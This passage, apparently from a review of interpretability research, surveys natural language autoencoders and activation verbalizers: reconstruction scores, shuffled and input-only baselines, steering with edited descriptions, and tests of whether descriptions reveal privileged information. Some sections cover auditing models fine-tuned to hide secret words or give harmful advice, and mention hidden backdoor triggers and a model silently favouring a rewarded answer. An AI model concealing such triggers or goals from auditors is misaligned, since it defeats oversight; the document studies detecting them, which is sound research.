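The group first ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added it to every description, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In a second version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and to 0.6% within 200. The group's explanation is that descriptions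 were limited to 150 tokens, and words that don't vary usefully with the activation take up room that other words could use.

A third version kept only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text. FVE still reached 0.67 after 540 steps. As with Bazzani and Mossing's 12 tokens, most of the score seems to come from the words just before the activation, and the paragraphs about genre and topic add little.

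Finally, the group asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. A reconstructor trained on these reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary summaries. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70, though nearly all the claims in the descriptions that began as false summaries were still false. Even in the false summaries, Claude had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor enough to start from. The training pressure that removed Carthage acts against text that doesn't help reconstruction, so a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation in a way that helps.

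### Random and shuffled descriptions

A high cosine similarity can come entirely from what a layer's activations have in common. Suppose the toy activations had a third coordinate that was always 10, so that hot and windy became (3, 1, 10). If the verbalizer always wrote "a weather report", the reconstructor would return (0, 0, 10), which would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with every activation.

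One baseline for such a figure comes from feeding the verbalizer random noise, having the reconstructor turn the resulting text into a vector, and comparing that vector with a real activation. This baseline tests only whether the system has learned what activations from this layer generally look like. If it gives a cosine similarity near 0, 0.95 looks like a great success, even though the text "a weather report" doesn't distinguish one report from another.

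A shuffled baseline pairs real descriptions with the wrong activations. The vectors rebuilt from these descriptions also contain the part that activations share, so correct pairs can score higher only because the description matches the activation.

| Descriptions | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A weather report" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "A hot day" or "a cold day" | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 |

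Describing every activation as "a weather report" easily beats noise but does no better than shuffled pairs. A more specific description, such as "a hot day", does beat shuffled pairs, because a shuffled description gives the wrong temperature half the time.

A researcher who trained his own NLA only on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B used both baselines to test how far it generalises. He applied it without retraining to activations from all 28 layers on 2,000 texts from the web, Wikipedia, medical papers, code and Reddit. From layer 10 to layer 25, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.5 and clearly above both baselines. But 0.5 is still poor, because it corresponds to a squared error of 1 between vectors of norm 1, and guessing the mean does at least as well. Reconstruction was best at layer 20. Rescaling the activations from other layers to the norms typical of layer 20 made almost no difference,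 so the decline at those layers comes from changes in direction.

All 28 layers beat the random baseline by a statistically significant margin, but the first two and the last did not beat the shuffled baseline. If the random baseline had been the only comparison, the NLA would have seemed to work on those three layers too, even though its descriptions there carried no detectable information about the individual text.

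Fine-tuning the target model can also take an NLA outside its training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the four released NLAs on 20 fine-tuned versions of each target model, all trained to keep a secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, FVE changed little or rose. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. Fine-tuning had also moved Llama's activations furthest on those prompts, by a median squared distance of 0.72 times the normal variance. Extensive further training on code changed one version of Qwen so much that the original NLA was no longer usable. Each test used only ten prompts of each kind.

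The same team tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on vectors. They took the activations of three words from an analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", computed king − man + woman, and had the NLA describe the result. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the fourth word, and the subtracted word hardly ever appeared. Association could explain part of this, since a description of "king" may mention a queen anyway. But in the analogies where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned the fourth word, the rate was still 77% to 82%.

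They also applied the idea of shuffling to the secret words, counting how often the descriptions for one fine-tuned model contained the other models' secret words. Most secret words appeared mainly in the descriptions for their own model. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared for all the models, so the NLA's high success rate on those two words is weak evidence that it read them from the activations.

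## From text back to a vector: whether the rebuilt activation works

Later layers of the target model use an activation to predict the next word. A rebuilt vector can be close to the original and still not work for that prediction, because low-variance directions hardly affect squared error but the later layers may rely on them.

In the toy example, suppose the word after each weather report is either "gusts" or "haze", and the model's prediction depends only on the second coordinate, the wind. The model gives "gusts" a probability of 0.9 if that coordinate is 1, 0.5 if it is 0 and 0.1 if it is −1. If "gusts" actually follows 90% of windy reports and 10% of calm ones, the model's cross-entropy, the average negative log probability it gives the correct next word, is 0.33 nats. Rebuilding (3, 1) from "a hot day" gives (3, 0), so the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the cross-entropy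 rises to 0.69 nats. Replacing every activation with the mean would raise it by the same amount. Rebuilding from "a windy day" gives (0, 1) and leaves the cross-entropy at 0.33 nats, even though FVE is only 0.1 for the wind descriptions, compared with 0.9 for the temperature descriptions.

### Replacing the activation

To run this test on a real model, researchers process a text as usual up to one layer, overwrite the activations there with their reconstructions, let the remaining layers finish, and measure the cross-entropy (CE). *SharedSAE* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, converts the result into a score:

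CE recovered = (CE_mean − CE_rebuilt) / (CE_mean − CE_original)

CE_mean is the cross-entropy after replacing every activation with the mean. The score is 1 if the reconstructions work as well as the originals and 0 if they work no better than the mean. In the toy case, "a hot day" scores 0 and "a windy day" scores 1. The same paper reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with the original activations and with the reconstructions, which can reveal changes that leave the cross-entropy the same.

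For sparse autoencoders, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the increase in cross-entropy for nine models, which ranges from 0.080 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy rises by 0.089 nats from an original 2.725, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 8.5%. A variant of the autoencoder that separately restores the direction along which the activations vary most made the increase 44% smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, but less than 1% smaller in Pythia-70M.

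*Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) applies a similar test to activations rebuilt from small images, some of which are trained to resemble target pictures. A stronger push toward the targets tended to come with higher reconstruction error and with model predictions further from the original ones. In another test, 5% noise left the most picture-like images with a similarity of 0.813 to their targets, but the KL divergence was 3.591, a very large change. The model apparently depended on image details that contribute little to what the images depict.

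No comparable measurement of next-token loss has turned up for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Bazzani and Mossing evaluate their descriptions in many ways but don't report this one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much better reconstructions do than mismatched pairs, but explicitly leaves open whether descriptions capture the model's downstream computation. Compute is hardly the obstacle. The Llama test above covered 17,931 predictions, and describing that many activations at 500 tokens each would take about nine million tokens, far fewer than an NLA's training run. Anyone running the test would have to copy the norm from the original activation, because the released reconstructor discards magnitude, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes.

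### Editing a description

What researchers have tested is whether a change in the words produces the matching change in behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a description z, change some of its words to get z′, and run the reconstructor R on both versions. The difference between the two outputs becomes a steering vector, which they rescale and add as described earlier:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

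h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The first test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation at the line break already mention a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting vector only at the line break. With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

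The second test changed a belief rather than a word the model was about to write. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the formula's last character, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" for even numbers, and averaged the vectors from five descriptions. Adding this average produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

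Since the edit doesn't contain the word "odd", the vector can't work simply by promoting that word. But the vector may not have conveyed a penalty either. Without the system prompt, Opus always gives an odd number, so a vector that merely erased the reward would have the same effect. The behaviour also depends on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

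### What a difference leaves untested

The edit method adds a difference, Δ, to the original activation, so it keeps anything the description omitted. For example, the activation for the hot and windy report is (3, 1), and the reconstructor turns the description "a hot day" into (3, 0). Changing "hot" to "cold" gives (−3, 0), so Δ is (−6, 0). Adding Δ at full length to the original activation gives (−3, 1), which is correct for a cold and windy day, although neither description mentions wind. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction gives (−3, 0), which loses the information about wind.

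Subtraction also cancels errors that both reconstructions share. If the reconstructor put every vector 5 units too far along some third direction, Δ would not change. A successful edit shows that the reconstructor turns a particular change in wording into a direction that affects the model. Testing whether the text contains the rest of the information the model uses requires replacing the full activation with its reconstruction.

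In the rhyme test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled the edited reconstruction to the original activation's norm and replaced the activation with it. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently made the model produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

The researchers suggest that the failure on Opus may have occurred because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or survived the reconstruction poorly. Later tokens can also attend to the line break's vectors from earlier layers, which the replacement doesn't change. The size of the change may matter too. If the original and edited reconstructions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, they are only 0.32 apart at norm 1, while steering with α = 0.5 moves the activation by half its length.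 Steering can therefore make a much larger change than the edited description implies.

### Edits that change how a model reasons

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited descriptions to change how often a reasoning model expresses doubt about its reasoning. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often start a paragraph with "Wait" to check what they just did. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B that produces descriptions ending with a prediction of what comes next. He replaced that prediction with a fixed sentence that anticipates either a doubt or the next step of the solution, and added the resulting vector once, at a paragraph break, with α = 0.25.

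| Vector added at the break | Doubt follows at ordinary breaks | Doubt follows at breaks before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the edit that predicts the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its words describe wherever such an effect was possible, and the random vectors had very little effect. Vitenko kept α small because at larger values even the control edits suppressed doubt, which would have hidden the differences caused by the edits' meaning.

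He then averaged the "next step" vectors from 35 breaks in a single solution and added the average at paragraph breaks in new problems, this time with α = 1. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Asking the model to be concise cut tokens by 34.9%. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 7 points. A more conventional vector, the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait", removed about as many doubts at the same strength but shortened the median reasoning by 27% instead of 55%.

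These edits worked even though the NLA rebuilds reasoning activations poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web pages and chat. Useful steering is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction is good or that the description is accurate. Vitenko points out that he never tested whether the verbalizer is necessary, and the reconstructor might produce a similar vector from two handwritten texts. One of the descriptions he includes is right that the model has found a contradiction, but it quotes a sentence that isn't in the reasoning.

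The reconstructor's directions also depend on wording more than the meaning requires. Five paraphrases of the "next step" sentence gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754. The "doubt" and "next step" edits have roughly opposite meanings, but their averaged vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.022. Reversing the "next step" vector at α = 0.25 almost doubled the number of doubts, while the averaged "doubt" vector had no clear effect on that number at any strength. Vitenko suggests that the activations may already contain most of what the "doubt" edit adds, since he took them from breaks where a doubt came next.

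### Describing differences between activations

The edit method turns a difference between two texts into a vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether an NLA can also turn a difference between vectors into text. In their analogies, descriptions of king − man + woman usually included "queen" and hardly ever "man". When the activations were taken at the words themselves, the first added word, here "woman", appeared in 27% to 34% of descriptions and the second, "king", in 45% to 78%. Descriptions with neither added word included the answer, here "queen", more often than the rest did, at 91% to 95%, so the verbalizer wasn't just naming an input and then a related word.

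The result depends on which token the activations come from. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, Qwen2.5-7B's descriptions named the answer 54% of the time. At the next token, which names the assistant's role, hardly any descriptions for any of the four models mentioned the answer. The experiment also doesn't show that the target model would treat the computed vector as "queen", because the team only described the vectors and didn't insert them into the model.

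Differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's are useful to an auditor because they leave out what the two models share. On prompts unrelated to a secret word, descriptions of these differences still named the word for most of the fine-tuned models. They did so most often at tokens before the user's message. Activations at those tokens are the same for every prompt, so an auditor doesn't need to find a revealing question or have the model write anything.

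An NLA reused in this way must work on fine-tuned activations. How far fine-tuning moves the activations only roughly predicts how well the NLA will work on them. In Gemma-3-27B, the median squared shift on prompts about the secret was about half the normal variance, but FVE fell by only 0.045 on average. In Llama-3.3-70B, a shift of the same size reduced FVE far more, although it stayed comparable to that of the original Qwen model.

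An NLA trained on ordinary activations isn't well suited to differences between activations, which lack the large component that all activations share. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore continued the training on differences and added a bonus for naming the secret word. For seven Qwen models with secret words that the training hadn't included, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Other models' secret words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, so the NLA had not just learned to list likely secrets. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

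The original NLAs did worse when fine-tuning had taught a type of behaviour instead of a word. For three models trained on harmful advice, an auditing agent that read the descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. It scored 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The descriptions tended to start with the genre and format of a text and mention the subject of the advice only in passing, so the agent focused on the genre.

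### Other ways from text to a direction

A text can also produce a working vector without a reconstructor. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn a written instruction, together with the target model's internal state, into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the closest precedent for their reconstructor, although a steering vector only has to change the output as instructed and doesn't have to match any activation. After training on thousands of instructions, HyperSteer did better than the best earlier steering methods, even on instructions it had never received, and about as well as putting the instruction in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a later method, FLAS, which learns for each concept which direction to move from each point in activation space.

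*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gets a direction from the target model itself. It starts from "lenses", methods that read an activation as a ranked list of single tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B has to identify the boundary around a black hole as the event horizon, a lens finds "black" but can't show whether the activation represents a black hole or black coffee. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this in general, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

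Their method, Concept Lens, uses the top tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. For each candidate C, the model reads a prompt that asks it to keep C in mind and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The phrase's direction comes from the activations over that unrelated sentence:

v(C) = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ(C) − mₜ)

where hₜ(C) is the activation at token t, mₜ is the usual activation at that token, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. Subtracting mₜ removes what the sentence about Paris contributes. Concept Lens then ranks the candidates by how well their directions agree with the original activation. Like the NLA, it ignores length.

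Gong and colleagues tested whether the directions preserve a phrase's identity by splitting words that are normally single tokens, such as "airport", into two. In five models, the direction built from the pieces matched the correct word out of 500 in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. On 2,400 sentences that require an unstated intermediate concept, Concept Lens placed that concept in the top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on the lens it started from. The rate for an earlier method that needs a fixed list of concepts was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to Concept Lens's candidates by hand, its rate was 80.2% to 98.8%, so most failures came from not proposing the phrase. Swapping one concept's direction for another's shifted the model's answers towards ones that fit the new concept. Like the edits, this swap tests one direction at a time and leaves the rest of the activation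 in place.

### What the missing variance could contain

With an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, an NLA's reconstructions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The error is often as large as a vector that can change behaviour. Vitenko's single edits moved an activation by a quarter of its length. At an FVE of 0.7, the typical error is larger than these edits if the variance of the normalised activations is above 0.21, since 0.3 × 0.21 ≈ 0.25².

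The effect of the error depends on its direction as well as its size, since his random vectors of the same length did very little. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any given direction. Losing the unexplained part may hardly affect the model if that part resembles random noise or the interference between features, but replacing the activation could do a lot of damage if the unexplained part lies along directions that later layers use.

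The part of an activation that the rebuilt version misses may contain useful information. Performance on Bazzani and Mossing's maths test declined during training, which suggests that the method for solving a problem may account for little of the variance. Other information may take longer to learn, since secret words and concepts that the researchers had added kept getting easier to find for most of the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to express some of its information in words. Their example is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods may detect in the activations even if the model can't describe it.

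The error also includes information the reconstructor added. If a description names the wrong king, the rebuilt vector may contain the direction for that king instead of the right one, and a model given this vector might continue the text with the wrong name. A replacement test could separate omissions from additions by correcting the rebuilt vector one direction at a time and measuring which corrections lower the cross-entropy.

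## Whether a description reports the activation or the text behind it

People who audit a model usually have the text it processed. In the toy example, "a hot day" is true and is enough to rebuild most of the vector, but anyone with the weather report already knows that the day was hot. A description is most useful for what it adds to the text, such as a conclusion the model has drawn or a fact it learned in training.

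It is hard to isolate what a description reveals beyond the input text. An activation encodes much of its input, so a verbalizer can reconstruct that input and use it to answer questions, as any language model could. The verbalizer can also draw on facts from its own training. In both cases, the answer can be correct without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input.

### Privileged information

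In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information about a model privileged if people can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. This excludes everything in the input and everything the model would reveal when asked. Many experiments test only the weaker claim that a description adds something to the text.

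Usable information gives a way to write this down. Let X be the text, D the description, Y the fact in question and V the methods available to the reader. The description's contribution is then

gain = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, D)

The first term is the reader's uncertainty about Y given only the text, and the second is their uncertainty given both the text and the description. If the reader can already find Y in the text, the first term is close to zero and no description can help much. A reader with a copy of the target model and unlimited computing power would never gain anything from a description, because they could compute everything the model does with the text.

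Researchers estimate the first term with an input-only baseline. They give a language model the text and the question but no activation, and compare its answers with the verbalizer's.

### Answering without the activation

Li and colleagues ran this baseline on a test that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. The text mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the question asks for a related fact, such as its currency. The other five categories of question link foods to countries, athletes to their sports and to their positions, products to companies, and stars to constellations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

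Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as both target model and verbalizer. One method gave a verbalizer trained on LatentQA the activations of every token, and the other, Patchscopes, used a single activation.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input-only baseline | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, although the trained Llama verbalizer beat it on the two questions about athletes. When Ministral read Llama's activations, even the trained version was right no more than 20% of the time in any category.

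A good score on this test therefore doesn't require any information about the target model beyond its input. Li and colleagues checked whether the activations contain enough of the input to explain the scores. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, and an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With activations from every token, it averaged 64%, the same as the trained verbalizer. With a single activation, it averaged 26% or 31%, depending on which model reconstructed the text. Patchscopes scored higher, at 38%, but it inserts the vector at each layer in turn and counts as correct if any answer is right. With one layer and one attempt, it averaged about 10%.

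### Facts that only the target model has learned

A better test uses facts that the verbalizer can only get from the activation. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including country of origin, favourite food and favourite board game, and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbalizers had not learned about any of these people. In the first version of the data, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the average over the six attributes.

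| Data the target model learned | Input-only baseline | Patchscopes | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time when the country fit the person's name, but only 3% of the time after the facts were shuffled. Its answers about the shuffled people matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the facts the target model had learned. Most of Patchscopes' remaining successes were on sports and board games, where few answers are likely and many attempts make a lucky guess probable.

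Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizer on a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 24% when the target model had also been trained on these people and 27% when it had not. Guessing among ten values would give 10%, so chance accounts for part of both scores. But a verbalizer that relied on the target's activations should have scored lower when the target had not been trained on these people.

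The activations may also have contained little easily extractable information, since a linear probe averaged only 25% on the target that had learned the facts. However, the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on more varied data recovered some facts about invented people.

### Text inversion

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) use the term "text inversion" for answers that paraphrase the text near an activation. Activation oracles are heavily trained to do this, because most of their training examples involve predicting nearby tokens. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about it, the oracle may have recovered the topic from the text and guessed the uncertainty.

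One way to prevent this is to keep the nearby text the same and change what came before it. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with information missing. In one pair, the complete version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 neutral fragments that fit the solutions to both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received activations from the same words in both contexts and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same judgement for both contexts in 53 of 54 cases. Without a probe on these activations, it is unclear whether the oracle failed to read the difference or the activations at these words didn't contain it.

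Another test used chains of reasoning in which a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer but the reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle had to distinguish ten of these from ten without a stated preference. Its AUROC was 0.60. This is the probability that a randomly chosen chain of the first kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen chain of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples it was fitted to, which inflates its score.

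The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers at 2,300 such points were correct and specific. When the researchers discarded answers that a language model could also give from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then took 15 solutions and changed the earlier reasoning without changing the words whose activations the oracle received. In one solution, the model checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared right before the tested words. Every answer that changed correctly repeated a keyword from just before the tested words.

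Jakkli and colleagues also found answers that came from the oracle's own training. Qwen models tend to withhold information about topics that are censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. The oracle could reveal some of it, but so could an ordinary Qwen that read the transcript, and on some topics the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. Training on questions and answers had apparently weakened the oracle's own censorship. The researchers recommend that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

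Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, addressed this problem by training on questions that text inversion doesn't answer. Their new oracles were only slightly more capable. This kind of training may reduce the incentive to recover text, but it can't teach an oracle to read information that the activations don't contain.

### The same text in three models

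Secret-word models allow a cleaner test because the text can stay the same while the model changes. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three fine-tuned versions of each of four models. One version hinted at "moon", one at "ship" and one at "snow". The researchers described these versions' activations with the original models' natural language autoencoders (NLAs), without retraining the NLAs.

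None of the prompts contained the secret words, and all three versions of a model processed identical text up to the start of the reply. A verbalizer that only recovered this text would describe all three versions the same way. The table shows how often the verbalizer named each version's own word and how often it named one of the other two words.

| Target model | Own word | Another version's word | Information about which version it is |
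|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% | 0.11 bits |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% | 0.33 bits |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 0.40 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.20 bits |

The last column follows from the two before it, assuming the two wrong words are equally common and a description without any of the words is uninformative. Identifying one of three equally likely versions takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The text provides 0 bits, and a description of one randomly chosen position provides between 0.11 and 0.40 bits.

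At one position in a prompt that asked Gemma-3-12B for the secret word, the three descriptions mentioned trivia about the moon, word associations for "ship", and vocabulary for snow and ice. All three also described the text as a quiz or word puzzle with content that wasn't in the prompt. The descriptions contained real information about the model but misdescribed its input.

The choice of words matters in such tests because some words appear often even when they are not the right answer. In the secret-word test by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B models with other secret words. Torrielli and colleagues control for this by counting how often each word appears for the wrong model.

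Secret words are also unusually easy to notice, because fine-tuning adds a concept that has nothing to do with the prompt. An auditor can look for words in the descriptions that don't fit the text. This doesn't work if the cause of a behaviour is in the text itself.

### When a description helps a weaker reader

Bazzani and Mossing tested what they call latent knowledge, information that a model recognises but can't or won't report when asked. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by native speakers of nine languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

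Qwen3-8B received either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. It had to identify the age group, period or native language. The request had 32 wordings, and for almost every one, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

The activations come from the document, so the descriptions can't add information about the writer, but they can make that information easier for Qwen to use. Bazzani and Mossing chose these attributes because they help predict the next word, while a model's training as an assistant probably doesn't teach it to report them. For example, a model may use signs of a writer's native language to predict the next grammatical mistake and still be bad at naming the language.

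The verbalizer may also have contributed some of the skill. Its warm start used summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the text, and these may have taught it to name things like period and style. It could then name them for text recovered from the activation. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries directly from the document would show how much of the improvement comes from training on the summaries.

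Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, although it did worse on age than on the other two attributes. These descriptions can therefore add little for a reader as capable as Opus. Bazzani and Mossing also did not measure the gain as defined above, because they gave Qwen either the document or the descriptions, but not both.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Auditors often want to know why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make this measurable by asking whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They call the method counterfactual prediction.

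In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a script with the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of error in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused most of the errors.

An automated system found thousands of such behaviours in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 cases remained after filtering. A language model read the transcript and a description of the edit and estimated the probability that the edit would be effective. It could also send up to five requests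 to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC.

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any model's predictions, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target. Opus reversed its judgement when given the NLA in 16% of cases where the edit worked and 10% where it didn't, so it wasn't simply ignoring the tools. Most of these changes were towards "no effect", so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones.

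The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but in a sample of 479 effective edits, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones. Adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

A description can draw attention away from the cause. In one case, a user asked about the goals set by streamers on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known example and that the setting didn't matter. When it had only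 the transcript, Opus had noticed that the name appeared nowhere except in that setting.

Bazzani and Mossing's hint-influence test also concerns what a model would have done. Qwen3-8B reads 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then a question with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen gives a wrong answer, a judge reads an NLA description of the activation at the last square and estimates whether the square caused the mistake. The researchers ran the question again without the square to find out whether it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to test whether descriptions reveal if the squares mark correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Scores on Bazzani and Mossing's test levelled off after the first 100 training steps, and giving the verbalizer more layers or positions didn't help.

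An input-only baseline is also useful when a description suggests a cause that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using NLAs, including the planned rhyme, and gave older Claude models a summary of each behaviour without its cause. For every behaviour, the models guessed the published cause within three attempts in at least 60% of trials. A capable model could therefore have proposed these causes without the NLA, though the NLA's evidence for them may still be valuable.

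### Why the results are compatible

The tests differ in how much the reader can already work out from the text. In the secret-word test, the text gives no information about which version of the model is being examined, so even an occasional correct word is a gain. In the native-language test, the text contains the answer, and whether a description helps depends on how well the reader can find it there. In the prompt-edit test, a strong reader already predicts well from the transcript but still needs the connection between a detail and the behaviour, which the descriptions rarely provide.

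The verbalizer may succeed on secret words and fail on invented people because the two tasks differ in what the model represents and what the verbalizer can describe. A model that is about to hint at the moon is likely to represent the moon throughout the prompt, and the original verbalizer can already describe that concept. A model that reads a person's name is less likely to represent their favourite drink before a question about it. If the drink is also made up, the verbalizer has never learned a word for it. The activation may then lack the fact, or contain it in a form that the verbalizer can't name, but the verbalizer's training still pushes it to give a plausible answer.

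It isn't yet clear whether descriptions fall short at counterfactual prediction because the activations lack the needed information or because the descriptions leave it out. The target model may not represent why it does something, because the cause lies in how its weights combine the inputs. Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. With the same training data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But the researchers also suggest that the information may be in the activations and that current tools fail to express it. Training verbalizers on the measured effects of edits would test this, provided that the baseline is a model trained on the same examples with only the text.

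## Identifying an activation without describing it truly

A description can carry information about an activation and still be false. Anthropic considers an explanation by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and a false explanation can do that. In the toy weather example, "a gale in Egypt" was enough to rebuild its activation exactly, although no report mentioned Egypt. "Report number one" would have worked too, as long as the verbalizer always used it for the same activation.

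### The case against reconstruction as a test of explanations

Šekrst and Geld build on this point to argue that an accurate reconstruction can't show that a description explains anything. Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of an internal state is faithful if the role it gives the state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score measures only how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.
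3. To rebuild the vector, the reconstructor needs to know which state the text refers to, but not what that state does.
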